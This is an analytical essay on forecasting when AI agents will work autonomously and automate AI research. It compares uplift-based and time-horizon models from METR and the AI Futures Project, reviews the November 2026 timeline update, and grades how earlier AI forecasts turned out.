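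The order also depends on which kind of autonomy the forecaster means. For the first instance of unsupervised work, average uplift hardly matters. Only one firm has to find one task that suits the best available agent, so the longest tasks agents have completed are a better guide. Wide use depends on thousands of firms with different tasks, costs and legal duties, and forecasters have found it harder to predict from technical progress. Open Philanthropy analysed forecasts on the website Metaculus and found that people had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. Driverless-car companies' forecasts were likewise further off for fleet size than for the date of the first service.

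The most important evidence about full replacement is the work that people still keep for themselves, which success rates on delegated tasks leave out. Forecasters also use milestones that sound like full replacement but require less. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI good enough that the leading AI company would keep it over its human programmers if it had to choose. A company could make that choice and still get better software from agents and engineers working together, just as teams of humans and computers beat chess engines alone for years after Deep Blue's victory.

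### Forecasting from uplift

Several models turn these signals into dates. The milestones in the table differ, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizons | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | Current uplift, growth in computing power and algorithms | 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032 |
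| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | New evidence from early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The December model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's dates earlier.

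METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, leaves out time horizons. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters and was extremely sensitive to one of them, which sets whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and applies Amdahl's law to AI that does a share f of the work almost instantly, which gives an uplift of 1 / (1 − f).

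Kwa assumed that AI already did between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, which means an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. As AI improves, the share of work it does, f, follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it. A parameter v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

In a rough calculation, the forecast depends more on v, how much each improvement in AI adds to automation, than on the current level of automation. At the start, the model has algorithms improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that pace stayed constant, going from 50% automation to 99% would take 2.7 years at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and 7.5 years at the slow end. Starting from 25% would add only 0.6 to 1.8 years. Several measurements of uplift over time would therefore narrow the forecast more than a perfect measurement of today's uplift,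 because they would show how large v is.

Kwa notes that nobody can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model's endpoint is also 99% automation, which falls short of full autonomy. At that point people work 100 times as fast but still do the last 1%, which may include deciding whether to trust the other 99%.

In August, the AI Futures Project made extrapolating uplift its preferred forecasting method. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one guess at a time.

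| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Target uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

The 1.04 comes from the new developers in METR's late-2025 trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The group prefers uplift to horizons mainly because the choice of target matters little with uplift. But a commenter on the post objected that even a huge speed-up of human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The full model partly addresses this objection by representing tasks that AI can do alone, but the simple version doesn't, since it assumes that a 20-fold speed-up and the ability to replace programmers arrive together.

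### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Kokotajlo had also thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By the time of the update, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

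A likelihood ratio can also compare models. If a rival model had given this acceleration a 40% chance, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one. That is a good reason to abandon the old parameters, but the new date depends on which model replaces them. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 (keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate) to mid-2028 (extending the trend in self-reported uplift). Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement has the same weakness as the agreement in August. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

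Tadepalli argues that the acceleration could easily have happened with much less help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling Anthropic's experimental computing power relative to the trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any extra contribution from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more computing power. Google DeepMind caught up in public models during 2026, although its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

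These objections make the acceleration more likely to be seen if autonomy is far off, which lowers its likelihood ratio. The ratio stays above 1 because Tadepalli expects AI to have contributed about as much as experimental computing power. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

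Tadepalli also points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Someone who thinks AI will lack training data for other professions has little reason to change that view because of what happened at Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

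Most of the recent forecasts of AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one, but seven weeks later raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a similar compromise. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd's review covers 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

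| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
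| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd also misread the benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so progress that is steady on that scale can look slow until shortly before scores become high.

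Company leaders did better than the other groups and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster could have done well by assuming whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. The same rule would have failed badly for driverless cars, where Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 is still far from coming true.

Todd is a little too harsh on forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Most of these measures have an automatic score or a published figure, so they are weak evidence of whether people expected unsupervised work too early or too late. Todd notes that forecasters were mostly right to expect no large effect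 on employment or GDP by now.

Uplift has been harder to forecast than benchmarks, partly because forecasters disagree about its past values. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In the August grading, research uplift was well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. Three months later, METR's findings led the group to put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

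Greenblatt's forecasts show how easily a few new models can move a careful forecaster. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cut this to about 15% in August, because that year's models had brought no very large jumps. By spring 2026 the forecast was just under 30%. These changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 for the evidence from early 2025 and about 2.4 for the evidence since then. The two nearly cancel, so someone who ignored all of this evidence and stayed at 25% would have ended up close to Greenblatt's later forecast.

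### From long tasks to full automation

Forecasters disagree most about whether longer time horizons eventually lead to full automation. Cotra argues that they might. An hour of debugging is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, but people routinely split a month-long project into parts. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others did the parts, and together they might keep a project of any size going.

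Greenblatt adds that an agent good enough at noticing and fixing its mistakes has no natural limit on how long it can work, so each doubling of its horizon should eventually come more easily than the last. Greenblatt believes this has already happened on software tasks that are easy to check. In Greenblatt's tests, agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on very large software projects after an hour or two of human guidance and occasional reminders, though the code was low quality.

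Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The AI Futures Project is unsure what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In 2025 Greenblatt expected research engineering to be fully automated about two years after agents became 80% reliable on month-long tasks, and the rest of AI research three to 18 months after that. Greenblatt has since shortened these forecasts, but still finds agents' judgement poor in many fields and improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

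The physicist and blogger titotal criticized the model behind *AI 2027*, arguing that people shouldn't base decisions on a model without a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data. The model's creators reply in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they also use other evidence and never asked anyone to trust the model completely. The criticism applies most strongly to time horizons longer than METR can measure, because there are no data there for a model to fit.

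Logs of long projects could help settle the question if they recorded what people corrected. If people mostly repair individual parts, they should no longer need to step in once agents can handle longer tasks. But agents could finish ever longer tasks and still need a person in charge if the corrections mostly change how the parts fit together or what the project is for.
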